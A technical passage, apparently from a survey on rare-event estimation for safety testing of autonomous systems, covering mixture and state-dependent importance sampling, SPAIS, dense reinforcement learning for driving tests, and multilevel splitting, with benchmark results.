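A single Gaussian proposal must either concentrate on one failure mode or widen to cover several and the space between them. Newer methods use a mixture of proposals, each of which can adapt to a different mode. One such method is subset adaptive importance sampling (SAIS), which Helal and Elvira (2025) introduced in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*.

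SAIS draws a batch from each of several Gaussians and tightens the failure threshold in rounds, as the cross-entropy method does. It assigns each sample to the Gaussian most likely to have produced it, then refits every Gaussian to its own samples, so they can't all converge on one large failure mode. The weight of a sample is its density under $p$ divided by the average of its densities under all the Gaussians. A sample with low density under the Gaussian that produced it therefore doesn't get an enormous weight if its density under another is high. If the effective sample size falls below half the number of samples while SAIS is fitting the Gaussians, it evens out the weights by raising them to a power below 1. The final estimate uses the original weights.

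One benchmark has two inputs, four separate failure regions and a failure probability of $6.4 \times 10^{-5}$. With four Gaussian proposals and 200 samples from each per round, SAIS had a relative error of 4.5%. It typically takes about ten rounds, or 8,000 evaluations, while counting would need about 7.7 million for the same error. CE-PMC, the method from *Rare Events via Cross-Entropy Population Monte Carlo* (2021), also uses several proposals, but it found only two of the four regions and had an error of over 450%. With two Gaussian proposals, the error of SAIS rose to 34%. Its accuracy therefore depends on having enough proposals, and a tester may not know how many failure regions there are.

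A second benchmark varies the number of inputs while keeping the failure probability at $2.33 \times 10^{-4}$. SS-IS is an older method with a single proposal:

| Inputs | SAIS | CE-PMC | SS-IS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $2.30 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.26 \times 10^{-4}$ | $5.72 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 40 | $2.32 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.41 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.10 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 60 | $2.29 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.65 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.70 \times 10^{-6}$ |
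| 80 | $2.13 \times 10^{-4}$ | $4.83 \times 10^{-4}$ | $5.56 \times 10^{-12}$ |

With 80 inputs, the single proposal gave an estimate that was too low by a factor of about 40 million. Its estimates varied by only about 50% between repetitions, so repeating the test would not have revealed the error.

Gaussians also fit curved failure regions poorly. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (Helal and Elvira, 2026) addresses this with FAMIS, which passes several Gaussians through a shared normalizing flow, a neural network that transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one. The flow's steps are reversible, so FAMIS can calculate the exact density of every sample, which it needs to compute the importance weights.

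FAMIS replaces the failure indicator with a smooth function of the score, which gradually sharpens during training. The training objective combines the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions. The direction used in the cross-entropy method penalises proposals for missing failures, while the reverse direction refines the fit in regions the proposals already cover. A further term pushes the Gaussians apart. FAMIS also uses a defensive mixture, drawing 30% to 50% of the early samples and 5% to 15% of the late ones from a very broad distribution. The final estimate uses only the learned proposals, so the broad distribution does not protect it against a failure mode that training missed.

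On a benchmark with 300 inputs and a failure probability of $3.71 \times 10^{-7}$, FAMIS estimates averaged $3.59 \times 10^{-7}$ and varied by 13% between repetitions. REIN, an earlier method with a single flow, did about equally well. The methods differed much more on a problem with 51 inputs, where one input controls the spread of all the others. The true value was $1.37 \times 10^{-5}$, and FAMIS averaged $1.36 \times 10^{-5}$. REIN averaged $3.03 \times 10^{-6}$, less than a quarter of the true value, although its estimates varied by only 3%.

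FAMIS used 72,000 evaluations per estimate. For the problem with 300 inputs, counting would need about 160 million evaluations to reach the same precision. If each run took 47 seconds, as in the truck simulations, 72,000 runs would take 39 days on one machine, so they would be feasible on a small cluster.

However, these benchmarks are mathematical formulas, and they are simpler than their number of inputs suggests. In the 300-input problem, failure depends only on the sum of the inputs and on the first nine inputs. In the problem behind the SAIS table, it depends only on the sum. A driving program's failure may instead depend on a few disturbances occurring in a particular order, at any point in a long run. A proposal over whole sequences then has to cover every possible starting time separately, as with three dropouts in a row among 200 readings.

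## Choosing each disturbance according to the current state

A state-dependent proposal, $q(x_t \mid s_t)$, generates each disturbance during the run, based on the current state. It can raise the dropout rate whenever a reading has just dropped out, so the same rule applies at every step.

### The failure probability from each state

Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability that a run now in state $s$ ends as a failure if the remaining disturbances follow the disturbance model. The state has to include everything that affects the outcome, such as the number of steps left and whether a failure has already happened. At the end of a run, $\mu(s)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. At any earlier step, it is the average over the possible next states:

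$$\mu(s) = \sum_x p(x \mid s)\,\mu(s')$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows $s$ after disturbance $x$, and the disturbances are the only source of randomness. For continuous disturbances, an integral replaces the sum.

The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. With five sensor readings, it gives these failure probabilities:

| Readings left | No current dropout | One dropout so far | Two in a row |
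|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 3 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 4 | $1.99 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.000101 | – |
| 5 | $2.98 \times 10^{-6}$ | – | – |

For example, suppose one reading has just dropped out and four are left. The next reading drops out with probability 0.01, and the failure probability is then 0.01. Otherwise the count returns to zero with three readings left, and the failure probability is then $10^{-6}$. The failure probability from the current state is the average of these, $0.01 \times 0.01 + 0.99 \times 10^{-6}$, or about 0.000101. The entry for five readings left is the failure probability of the whole run. For 200 readings, the table would have about 600 entries, compared with $2^{200}$ possible sequences.

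### A proposal with zero variance

The values $\mu(s)$ show how to draw runs from the failure distribution one step at a time. The probability that disturbance $x$ comes next and the run then fails is $p(x \mid s)\,\mu(s')$. Dividing by the probability of failure from $s$ gives the probability of $x$ given that the run will fail:

$$q^*(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\,\mu(s')}{\mu(s)}$$

The importance weight of a failing run is then a product in which nearly everything cancels:

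$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(x_t \mid s_t)}{q^*(x_t \mid s_t)} = \frac{\mu(s_1)}{\mu(s_2)} \times \frac{\mu(s_2)}{\mu(s_3)} \times \cdots \times \frac{\mu(s_T)}{\mu(s_{T+1})} = \mu(s_1)$$

The last denominator, $\mu(s_{T+1})$, is 1 because the run failed. Every run has the same weight, the failure probability, so the variance is zero.

In the sensor example, the rule gives these dropout probabilities:

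| Situation | Dropout probability of the next reading |
|---|---|
| Start of the run | 0.339 |
| The first reading dropped out | 0.990 |
| The first two dropped out | 1 |
| The system has already failed | 0.01 |
| The first reading arrived | 0.503 |
| The first two arrived | 1 |

For the sequence 11100, the first three readings contribute factors of $0.01/0.339$, $0.01/0.990$ and $0.01/1$ to the weight. The last two contribute factors of 1 because the rule returns to the original dropout rate once the system has failed. The product is $2.98 \times 10^{-6}$. The sequence 10111 has the same weight and appears in 0.3% of runs, which matches its share of failures in operation.

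If the tester draws a random starting state from its usual distribution, some variance remains because each run's weight is $\mu(s_1)$, which depends on the starting state. In the earlier example where one start in a hundred is on an icy road, the relative variance would be about 63, compared with 2,000 for counting. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) derives a similar result for diffusion models, where the only remaining variance comes from the distribution of starting points if every step follows the rule, known there as Doob's h-transform.

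Randomness that the tester doesn't control also leaves some variance, because the same disturbance can lead to different next states. Hidden memory in the system under test has a similar effect, because two situations that look the same to the tester may have different failure probabilities. The weights are still correct in both cases, but they are no longer all equal.

### The rule needs the answer in advance

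A tester can't apply the rule directly, for the same reason as with the failure distribution: it contains the failure probability the tester wants to estimate. It also contains the failure probability from every other state. In practice, testers replace $\mu(s)$ with an approximation, $v(s)$, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

$$q(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\,v(s')}{\sum_{\tilde{x}} p(\tilde{x} \mid s)\,v(\tilde{s}')}$$

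where $\tilde{s}'$ is the state that follows disturbance $\tilde{x}$. *Path-ZVA* (2018) uses this approach for systems whose components break down and undergo repair. As with the failure predictor of Uesato and colleagues, only the relative values of $v$ matter, and errors in them don't bias the estimate as long as $v$ is above zero wherever a failure is still possible.

A rough approximation can be enough. In the sensor system with 200 readings, the relative variance is 5,100 with counting and about 2,000 with the best constant dropout rate. Suppose the tester leaves the dropout rate at 0.01 but raises it to 0.5 after one dropout and to 0.9 after two in a row. About 59% of runs then fail, and the relative variance falls to about 2.3. Reaching a 10% relative error takes around 230 runs, compared with 510,000 for counting.

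Also raising the rate to 0.9 after a single dropout would increase the relative variance to about 170,000, far higher than that of counting. Over 200 readings, most failing runs also contain isolated dropouts that don't lead to failure. This proposal rarely leaves a dropout isolated, and each time it does, the weight grows by a factor of about 10. Near the start of a run, the exact rule uses rates of only 0.015, 0.35 and 0.98, because a run that doesn't fail now has many later chances to fail. A state-dependent proposal can therefore still produce uneven weights if it makes disturbances too likely in states from which the system usually recovers.

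Probability theorists studied state-dependent proposals before safety testers adopted them. *Dynamic importance sampling for uniformly recurrent Markov chains* (2005) was partly a response to cases in which a fixed proposal, chosen using the mathematics of very unlikely events, performed very poorly. *Asymptotic optimality of the cross-entropy method for Markov chain problems* (2010) showed that the cross-entropy method leads to the zero-variance rule in these problems if the proposal family is flexible enough to contain that rule. The constant dropout rate in the previous section does not meet this condition.

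### Dynamic programming on a grid

Working backwards through a table of states, as in the sensor example, is called dynamic programming. Chryssanthacopoulos, Kochenderfer and Williams used it in 2010 to estimate the probability of conflicts between aircraft. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) applied it to a simulated car turning left onto a two-lane road. The disturbances act on the other cars, which can speed up, slow down, toggle a turn signal or change whether they will turn. At each step, each of these cars has a 97.6% chance of no disturbance.

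Positions and speeds are continuous, so the table needs a grid. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer used 15 values for each. Together with the lane and the turn signal, this gives 900 states per car. Two cars have 810,000 combinations, which is manageable, but five cars have about $6 \times 10^{14}$.

For five cars, they therefore split the scene into four problems, each containing the car under test and one other car, and solved each with its own table. A neural network then combined the four failure probabilities, weighting each according to the state. The network also learned its own estimate from runs of the full simulator, to account for interactions that the pairs miss. The number of possible disturbances was another obstacle, since seven options for each of four cars make 2,401 combinations per step. Allowing only one car to deviate at a time reduced this to 28, but it also ruled out failures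 that need two cars to deviate at once.

The table below shows the share of runs that ended in a collision:

| Method | Two cars | Five cars |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance model | 0.8% | 0.11% |
| All disturbances equally likely | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.9% | 0.27% |
| Dynamic programming | 16.7% | 22.2% |

The collisions found by dynamic programming were also much more probable under the disturbance model than those found by making all disturbances equally likely. In one, a car signalled a turn but drove straight on, and the car under test pulled out in front of it.

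With exact values of $\mu(s)$, every run from a state where a collision is possible would end in one, so part of the gap between 22% and 100% comes from error in the approximation. The experiments measured only how often collisions occurred, and Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer left estimating the failure probability to future work.

A learned $\mu(s)$ can help with testing later versions of the same system. In *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, Corso (2021) started new tests from the functions learned in earlier ones, which reduced the number of simulations needed.

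### Policy gradients

A neural network can replace the table when there are too many states to list. *A Short Report on Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulation in Diffusions* (2025) explains that, for systems driven by continuous random noise, finding the best proposal is equivalent to finding the best way to steer the system, which is why methods from control and reinforcement learning apply here.

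Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) developed two such methods in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*. The policy-gradient method is the cross-entropy method with a proposal given by a neural network that takes the state and outputs a distribution over disturbances. The value-based method trains a network to predict the failure probability after each disturbance and puts the predictions into the zero-variance rule.

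The test system was a controller that balances a pendulum for 20 steps while random torques push on it. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, so there are two failure modes. With continuous torques, the failure probability is $1.96 \times 10^{-5}$. Each method had 50,000 simulations per trial, and the table shows the average size of the error over ten trials as a fraction of the true value:

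| Method | One proposal | Two proposals | Four proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 1.03 | – | – |
| Cross-entropy, ignoring the state | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Policy gradient | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Value-based | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

With one proposal, the policy-gradient method usually found only one direction of fall, and its estimates were 51% too low on average, so using the state was not enough to prevent mode collapse. When a second proposal was added, each specialised in one direction. The second proposal improved the value-based method less, probably because both of its proposals were trained on the same stored runs and each was fitted to both directions.

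The error of 0.10 is close to the smallest this experiment could measure. The reference value came from five million ordinary simulations, which produced about 98 failures, so its own relative error is about 10%. In early experiments, both methods failed when each step had many disturbances, and Corso, Kim and colleagues suggested that a simple Gaussian might be too limited for such problems.

### Dense reinforcement learning for driving

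Traffic simulations have many more steps than the pendulum, and in most of these steps nothing the other drivers do could cause a crash. Such steps add noise to the training data. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) removes them and trains only on critical states, in which the choice of manoeuvre can affect the chance of a crash. A separate measure of danger, based on a model of traffic, identifies these states. In a comparison, the method discarded 99.3% of the steps and learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress.

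One method for estimating a crash rate uses a neural network to set the probability that a selected car makes a dangerous manoeuvre at a given moment. A measure of danger selects the car and the manoeuvre. At all other times, traffic follows a model based on recorded driving, so most steps leave the importance weight unchanged. This prevents much of the variation in weights that normally builds up over a long run.

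The network earns a higher reward when the estimate has a lower variance. If the network also controls the traffic that produces its training data, it can raise its reward by avoiding crashes that have large weights. The measured variance then falls only because those crashes no longer appear in the data. In an experiment that trained the network this way, the estimated crash rate was too low. Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting the training data with a fixed policy that made a dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time in critical states.

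They compared how many tests each approach needed for a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30%:

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulation, three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Simulation, roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

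The reported speed-up is roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times. The largest gains are from the test tracks, where a real car drove among simulated vehicles and Feng and colleagues used simpler models of the other drivers. These figures also leave out the training simulations, which ran on 500 processor cores. This extra computation matters less if testers can reuse the trained traffic. The same traffic worked for a second driving program without further training, and testing was again about 1,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic.

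To check for bias, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million tests of the first program in ordinary simulated traffic. At the measured crash rate of $1.58 \times 10^{-7}$ per test, those tests would produce about 37 crashes, so the resulting reference estimate has a relative error of about 16%. Its agreement with the estimate being checked rules out a large bias, but not one of 10%.

### SPAIS

The most direct attempt to make state-dependent proposals work for long runs with many disturbances is SPAIS, short for State-dependent Proposal Adaptive Importance Sampling, which Delecki and colleagues introduced in December 2024. It learns from a set of runs that gradually comes to resemble the failure distribution:

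1. Train the proposal to imitate the disturbance model, then draw an initial set of $N$ runs.
2. Draw $N$ new runs from the current proposal and store their scores and importance weights.
3. Compare each new run with one in the set, and decide at random whether to replace the old run.
4. Adjust the proposal so that the disturbances in the set become more likely.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then estimate the failure probability from all the stored scores and weights.

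The proposal is a Gaussian whose mean and covariance come from neural networks that take the state as input. The networks need to output a distribution for only one step, even if a run has 200. As before, the densities of the system's actions and the simulator's responses cancel in the importance weight, which leaves one factor per step:

$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(x_t \mid s_t)}{q_\theta(x_t \mid s_t)}$$

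The replacement in step 3 uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for sampling from a distribution whose normalising constant is unknown. These methods build a chain of samples. At each step, they generate a candidate and either move to it or stay at the current sample, with probabilities chosen so that the chain eventually visits each region in proportion to its probability. The Metropolis–Hastings rule is the standard way to choose these probabilities. It uses only the ratio of two densities, so the unknown constant cancels. However, each sample depends on the previous one, and a chain can stay in one region for a long time before reaching another.

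In SPAIS, the candidate $\tau'$ is a fresh run from the proposal, and it replaces the current run $\tau$ with probability

$$a(\tau, \tau') = \min\left(1, \frac{w(\tau')}{w(\tau)}\right)$$

if both runs are failures. In the sensor example with a dropout rate of 0.5, suppose the current run is 01110 and the candidate is 11111. The candidate's weight is 9,801 times smaller, so the chain almost always keeps 01110. In the opposite case, it always moves. In the long run, 01110 appears 9,801 times as often as 11111, just as it does in operation.

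Nearly all the early runs are safe and have zero density under the failure distribution, so the rule could not tell a near miss from an uneventful run. SPAIS therefore replaces the failure indicator during training with a smooth curve:

$$\tilde{p}(\tau) \propto p(\tau) \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f(\tau) - \gamma)/\beta}}$$

Delecki and colleagues set $\beta = 0.01$, which gives a run exactly at the threshold a factor of 0.5. A run scoring 0.05 below the threshold gets 0.0067, and one scoring 0.1 below gets 0.000045. The acceptance rule multiplies each weight by this factor, so near misses tend to replace safer runs and failures tend to replace near misses.

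Step 4 updates the networks to increase the sum of $\log q_\theta(x_t \mid s_t)$ over all steps of the runs in the set. The cross-entropy method has the same goal but uses importance weights to represent the failure distribution, so one run with an enormous weight can dominate an update. SPAIS counts each run in the set equally. The final estimate uses the real failure indicator and the ordinary weights, so the smooth curve doesn't bias it.

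### Tests of SPAIS on four systems

Delecki and colleagues tested SPAIS on the pendulum and three larger systems:

| System | Failure | Failure probability | Disturbances per step | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Tilts more than 45 degrees | $1.96 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1 | 20 |
| Crosswalk | Car hits a pedestrian | $5.90 \times 10^{-5}$ | 5 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Mid-air collision | $2.23 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1 | 40 |
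| F-16 ground collision avoidance | Aircraft hits the ground | $6.59 \times 10^{-5}$ | 6 | 200 |

Each method had ten trials per system, with 50,000 simulations per trial. Each cell below shows the average relative error, its spread between trials and, in brackets, the average size of the error, ignoring its sign. A negative relative error means the estimates were too low.

| Method | Pendulum | Crosswalk | Aircraft | F-16 |
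|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | −0.39 ± 0.99 (0.81) | 0.15 ± 0.36 (0.28) | 0.30 ± 0.55 (0.54) | 0.39 ± 0.88 (0.74) |
| Cross-entropy, ignoring the state | −0.54 ± 0.05 (0.53) | −0.22 ± 0.11 (0.22) | −0.18 ± 0.50 (0.26) | 0.63 ± 1.75 (1.13) |
| Policy gradient | −0.41 ± 0.28 (0.47) | −0.26 ± 0.55 (0.41) | −0.91 ± 0.10 (0.91) | −0.91 ± 0.45 (0.94) |
| SPAIS | −0.04 ± 0.06 (0.06) | −0.02 ± 0.13 (0.09) | −0.05 ± 0.27 (0.18) | 0.06 ± 0.10 (0.09) |

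SPAIS had the smallest error on all four systems. The F-16 result is the most impressive because each run has 1,200 random inputs. The proposal learned to increase the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft pulls up, which delays the manoeuvre. A proposal that doesn't depend on the state can't time its disturbances this way and has to be wide at every step.

The cross-entropy estimates for the pendulum were precise but wrong. The proposal pushed in only one direction and found only one of the two failure modes, so its estimates of the failure probability were 54% too low on average, with a spread of only 0.05.

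SPAIS found both modes with a single Gaussian because it uses the state to push the pendulum in whichever direction it is leaning. The policy-gradient method could have learned the same rule, but with one proposal it usually didn't. SPAIS probably did better because its set of runs can keep examples of falls in both directions from one update to the next.

SPAIS's advantage over policy gradients on the pendulum is smaller than it appears in the table. Corso, Kim and colleagues had reported an average error of 0.10 for policy gradients with two proposals, on a pendulum with the same failure probability and number of simulations. That is much closer to SPAIS's 0.06 than the table's 0.47 is. On the aircraft system, the cross-entropy method's error of 0.26 is also not far from SPAIS's 0.18.

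The reference values are themselves estimates from $10^7$ ordinary simulations of each system. For the pendulum, that means about 196 failures and a relative error of about 7%, so the average error of −0.04 could come entirely from the reference. An error in the reference shifts every trial in the same direction, so it doesn't affect the spread between trials. To match the spread of SPAIS, counting would need about 14 million simulations for the pendulum, 1.5 million for the F-16, 1 million for the crosswalk and 600,000 for the aircraft system. SPAIS reduced the number of simulations by a factor of about 280 for the pendulum and 12 for the aircraft system, the largest and smallest reductions. These factors are rough, since ten trials give only an approximate spread.

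All four failure probabilities are above $10^{-5}$, so the estimates could be checked by counting failures. The results don't show that SPAIS would work at $10^{-9}$. At that probability, the first batches would contain no near misses unless the score led the proposal towards failure over a much longer distance.

### Later work

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repetition of the SPAIS experiments or a test of SPAIS on a commercial system. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) continued the work on dense reinforcement learning. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies state-dependent proposals to text generation, where the state is the text so far.

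Much of the other recent work tries instead to improve proposal distributions over whole runs. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) uses mixtures of simplified Gaussians. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) searches for failures among the simple random inputs of a normalizing flow, where separate failure modes can lie closer together.

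Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, address the lack of a guaranteed upper limit on the failure probability. They sample only the starting conditions, using a defensive mixture that draws a fraction $1-\alpha$ of them from the original distribution. If $\bar{Z}$ is the usual weighted estimate and $\hat{V}$ the sample variance of the weighted indicators, then with confidence $1-\delta$,

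$$\mu \le \bar{Z} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}\ln(2/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(N-1)(1-\alpha)}$$

In a test of a car braking behind another, this limit approached the true failure probability faster than the limit from counting did. But because of the last term, the method needs many runs to show that failures are very rare. With 95% confidence and $\alpha = 0.5$, a limit of $10^{-4}$ takes at least 172,000 runs, even if the first two terms are zero, while counting needs only 30,000 runs without a failure. The method is more useful when failures occur and the tester wants a limit close to their true probability.

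## Reaching rare failures through intermediate levels

Multilevel splitting estimates a very small probability as a product of larger ones. It starts with ordinary runs, keeps those that came closest to failing, and uses copies of them to get closer still. It has no proposal distribution or importance weights, so it avoids the uneven weights that long runs can cause in importance sampling.

Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, trace the idea to Kahn and Harris's 1950s work on particle transmission. Structural engineers know the method as subset simulation, the name Au and Beck gave it in 2001. It belongs to sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that move a population of samples through a series of distributions by copying the promising ones and perturbing the copies. *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient* (2025) lists recent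 uses in autonomous driving, climate simulation and fusion energy.

### A product of conditional probabilities

The tester places thresholds $\gamma_1 < \gamma_2 < \dots < \gamma_K = \gamma$ on the way to failure. A run that reaches one threshold has also reached all the lower ones, so

$$\mu = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P_k, \qquad P_k = \Pr\big[f(\tau) \ge \gamma_k \,\big|\, f(\tau) \ge \gamma_{k-1}\big]$$

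with $\gamma_0 = -\infty$. If each of nine thresholds stops 90% of the runs that reached the one before, the failure probability is $0.1^9 = 10^{-9}$, yet every factor is easy to estimate by counting.

With $N$ runs per level, the estimate of $P_k$ has a squared relative error of $(1-P_k)/(P_k N)$, as in ordinary counting. When independent estimates are multiplied, their squared relative errors approximately add up:

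$$\varepsilon^2 \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1-P_k}{P_k N}$$

For nine levels of 0.1 this is $81/N$. A relative error of 10% takes 8,100 runs per level, or about 73,000 in total, compared with $10^{11}$ for counting. The number of levels matters less than one might expect, as long as there are enough of them:

| Levels | Probability of passing each | Runs per level | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
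| 1 (counting) | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{11}$ | $10^{11}$ |
| 3 | 0.001 | 300,000 | 900,000 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 8,100 | 73,000 |
| 13 | 0.2 | 5,100 | 66,000 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 3,000 | 90,000 |

These totals assume that the runs at each level are independent draws from the runs that reached the previous threshold, but in practice the copies resemble each other. Cérou and Guyader show that the error is then the sum above plus extra terms that depend on how thoroughly the perturbations mix the copies, so the sum is a lower bound on the error.

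### The adaptive algorithm

Testers rarely know in advance where to put the thresholds. The adaptive version finds them during the test:

1. Draw $N$ disturbance sequences from the disturbance model, simulate them and record the scores.
2. Sort the runs by score. Set the next threshold $\gamma_k$ to the score that the best fraction reached, say the best 10%, or to $\gamma$ if that is lower.
3. Record the fraction of runs that reached $\gamma_k$. This is the estimate of $P_k$.
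4. Discard the other runs and replace each with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor.
5. Perturb every copy several times with a Markov chain that never accepts a score below $\gamma_k$.
6. Return to step 2, unless $\gamma_k = \gamma$. In that case, multiply the recorded fractions to get $\hat\mu$.

The Markov chain in step 5 has to leave the distribution of runs above the threshold unchanged. If the disturbances are independent standard Gaussians, a suitable move is

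$$x' = \frac{x + \sigma z}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

where $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ sets the size of the change. The new sequence has the same distribution under $p$ as the old one, so the program only has to simulate it and check its score. If the score is at least $\gamma_k$, it keeps the new sequence; otherwise it goes back to the old one. Each attempt costs a simulation. In the example with nine levels, ten moves per run at every level after the first would raise the total from 73,000 to about 660,000.

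The fraction of runs kept in each round is a compromise. Discarding few runs makes each $P_k$ large and easy to estimate but requires more rounds, while discarding many gives the tester more simulations to run in parallel in each round.

Choosing thresholds from the same runs that estimate the probabilities introduces a small bias, which shrinks as $N$ grows. Cérou and Guyader proved that, for large $N$, adaptive thresholds give the same precision as the best fixed ones. Botev and Kroese (2008), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Rare-event Probability Estimation, Combinatorial Optimization, and Counting*, avoid the bias by choosing the thresholds in a pilot run of 400 samples and holding them fixed in the main run.

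Botev and Kroese tested this approach on a network with 150 random edge lengths, estimating the probability that the shortest path exceeds a limit. Using eight levels, with passing probabilities between 0.09 and 0.30, they estimated about $5.9 \times 10^{-8}$, with a relative error of 2% over ten trials. With the same budget of 2.8 million samples, the cross-entropy method gave $2 \times 10^{-8}$, with a relative error of 106%. Part of this advantage would disappear with a black box, because they used the network's formulas to redraw each length from exactly the range that keeps the shortest path long enough, so they never had to reject a move.

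### Perturbing a sequence or branching a run

The algorithm above changes a whole disturbance sequence and simulates it again from the start, so the tester only needs to submit sequences and receive scores.

The alternative is to branch a run partway through. When a run first crosses a threshold, the simulator saves its state, and copies of the run continue from there with new random disturbances. López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, require that the simulator be able to resume from a saved state and that the randomness after that point be independent of what came before. The second requirement is easy to violate because a saved state often includes the state of the random number generator, and if the tester restores that too, every copy continues identically. A simulator that can only replay seeds, like the one for ACAS X, can still branch by replaying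 the old seeds up to the crossing and using new ones afterwards.

Branching avoids repeating the beginning of each run, and the copies need no accept-or-reject step. But all the copies of a run share its past. Johansen, Del Moral and Doucet, in *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for Rare Events*, warn that after many rounds of copying, the final runs may descend from only a few beginnings. They also note that branching works poorly when one large shock causes the failure, because there is no gradual build-up during which to branch.

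Johansen and colleagues tested their method on a random walk of 15 Gaussian steps, which ends above 30 with a probability of about $5 \times 10^{-15}$. An earlier method that copies runs while extending them reached the target in only one of ten trials with 1,000 runs, and in five of ten with 20,000. Johansen and colleagues instead perturbed whole sequences and replaced the hard thresholds with an S-shaped curve, like the one in SPAIS, which they gradually sharpened. With only 100 sequences, their estimates were close to the true value. However, they used 3,500 stages and compared 25 possible changes to each sequence at every stage, for a total of nearly nine million score evaluations. That many evaluations take little computing time when each is a sum of 15 numbers, but would take a great deal with a driving simulator.

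### Levels in the sensor example

For the five sensor readings, the natural levels are one, two and three dropouts in a row:

| Level | Share of all runs that reach it | Probability of passing from the previous level | $(1-P_k)/P_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dropout | 0.049 | 0.049 | 19 |
| Two in a row | $3.97 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.0081 | 122 |
| Three in a row | $2.98 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.0075 | 132 |

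The last column adds up to 274, so splitting needs about 27,400 runs per level, or 82,000 in total, for a 10% error. Counting needs 34 million. Importance sampling with a dropout rate of 0.5 needs only 940, because it makes dropouts common, while in splitting they still occur at their usual rate.

The levels are also too far apart. Six equally spaced levels would each have a passing probability of 0.12 and would reduce the total to about 26,000 runs. The current score has no values between one dropout and two, so the tester would need a finer score. Suppose a reading drops out when its signal strength is in the weakest 1%. The score could then measure how close three consecutive readings came to dropping out together. The first threshold would require all three to be in the weakest 38%, the second in the weakest 18%, and so on down to 1%.

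Coarse levels can also end a test early. With 100 runs per level, there is a 44% chance that none goes from one dropout to two, which ends the test with an estimate of zero.

The choice of perturbation also matters here. Suppose the current sequence is 01000 and must keep at least one dropout. If the program redraws one reading at a time, it almost always changes nothing, and it can't remove the only dropout. The dropout can move only if a second one appears first, which has a 1% chance each time the program redraws one of the other readings. Copies of 01000 therefore stay identical for a long time. Swapping two readings at random fixes this, because it can move the dropout without changing the sequence's probability. The program still needs to redraw readings, because swaps never change the number of dropouts.

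In branching, a run whose first dropout is at the fourth or fifth reading passes the first level, but too few readings remain for it to fail. These runs make up 39% of those that pass, and they raise the total number of runs needed for a 10% error from 82,000 to about 98,000. If the score ignores dropouts that come too late to lead to a failure, the total falls to about 69,000. The best score for branching is the failure probability from the current state, $\mu(s)$, which is also the function a zero-variance proposal needs.

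### When the score points the wrong way

Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, proved that branching with adaptive thresholds gives an unbiased estimate for any choice of score and any number of runs. The proof requires that when several runs tie at the threshold score, the algorithm discards all of them and records the fraction it actually discarded. One version that always discarded a fixed number of runs estimated a probability of $1.4 \times 10^{-12}$ instead of $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$. Ties are unavoidable with a score like the number of dropouts, since 95% of the initial runs score zero.

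An unbiased estimate can still be wrong nearly every time. Bréhier and colleagues simulated a particle that has a probability of around $10^{-10}$ of crossing from one valley to another through either of two channels. They compared three scores: the distance from the start, the distance to the goal, and the horizontal position. Each estimate used 100 runs, and they made six million estimates for each score.

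| Score | Mean of all estimates | Mean without the 100 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the start | $6.2 \times 10^{-11}$ | $5.6 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| Distance to the goal | $1.3 \times 10^{-10}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| Horizontal position | $6.5 \times 10^{-11}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-11}$ |

With the second score, 100 of six million estimates accounted for 90% of the average. A tester who repeated the procedure a few thousand times would probably get no estimates that large, and would report a probability several times too low with a misleadingly narrow confidence interval.

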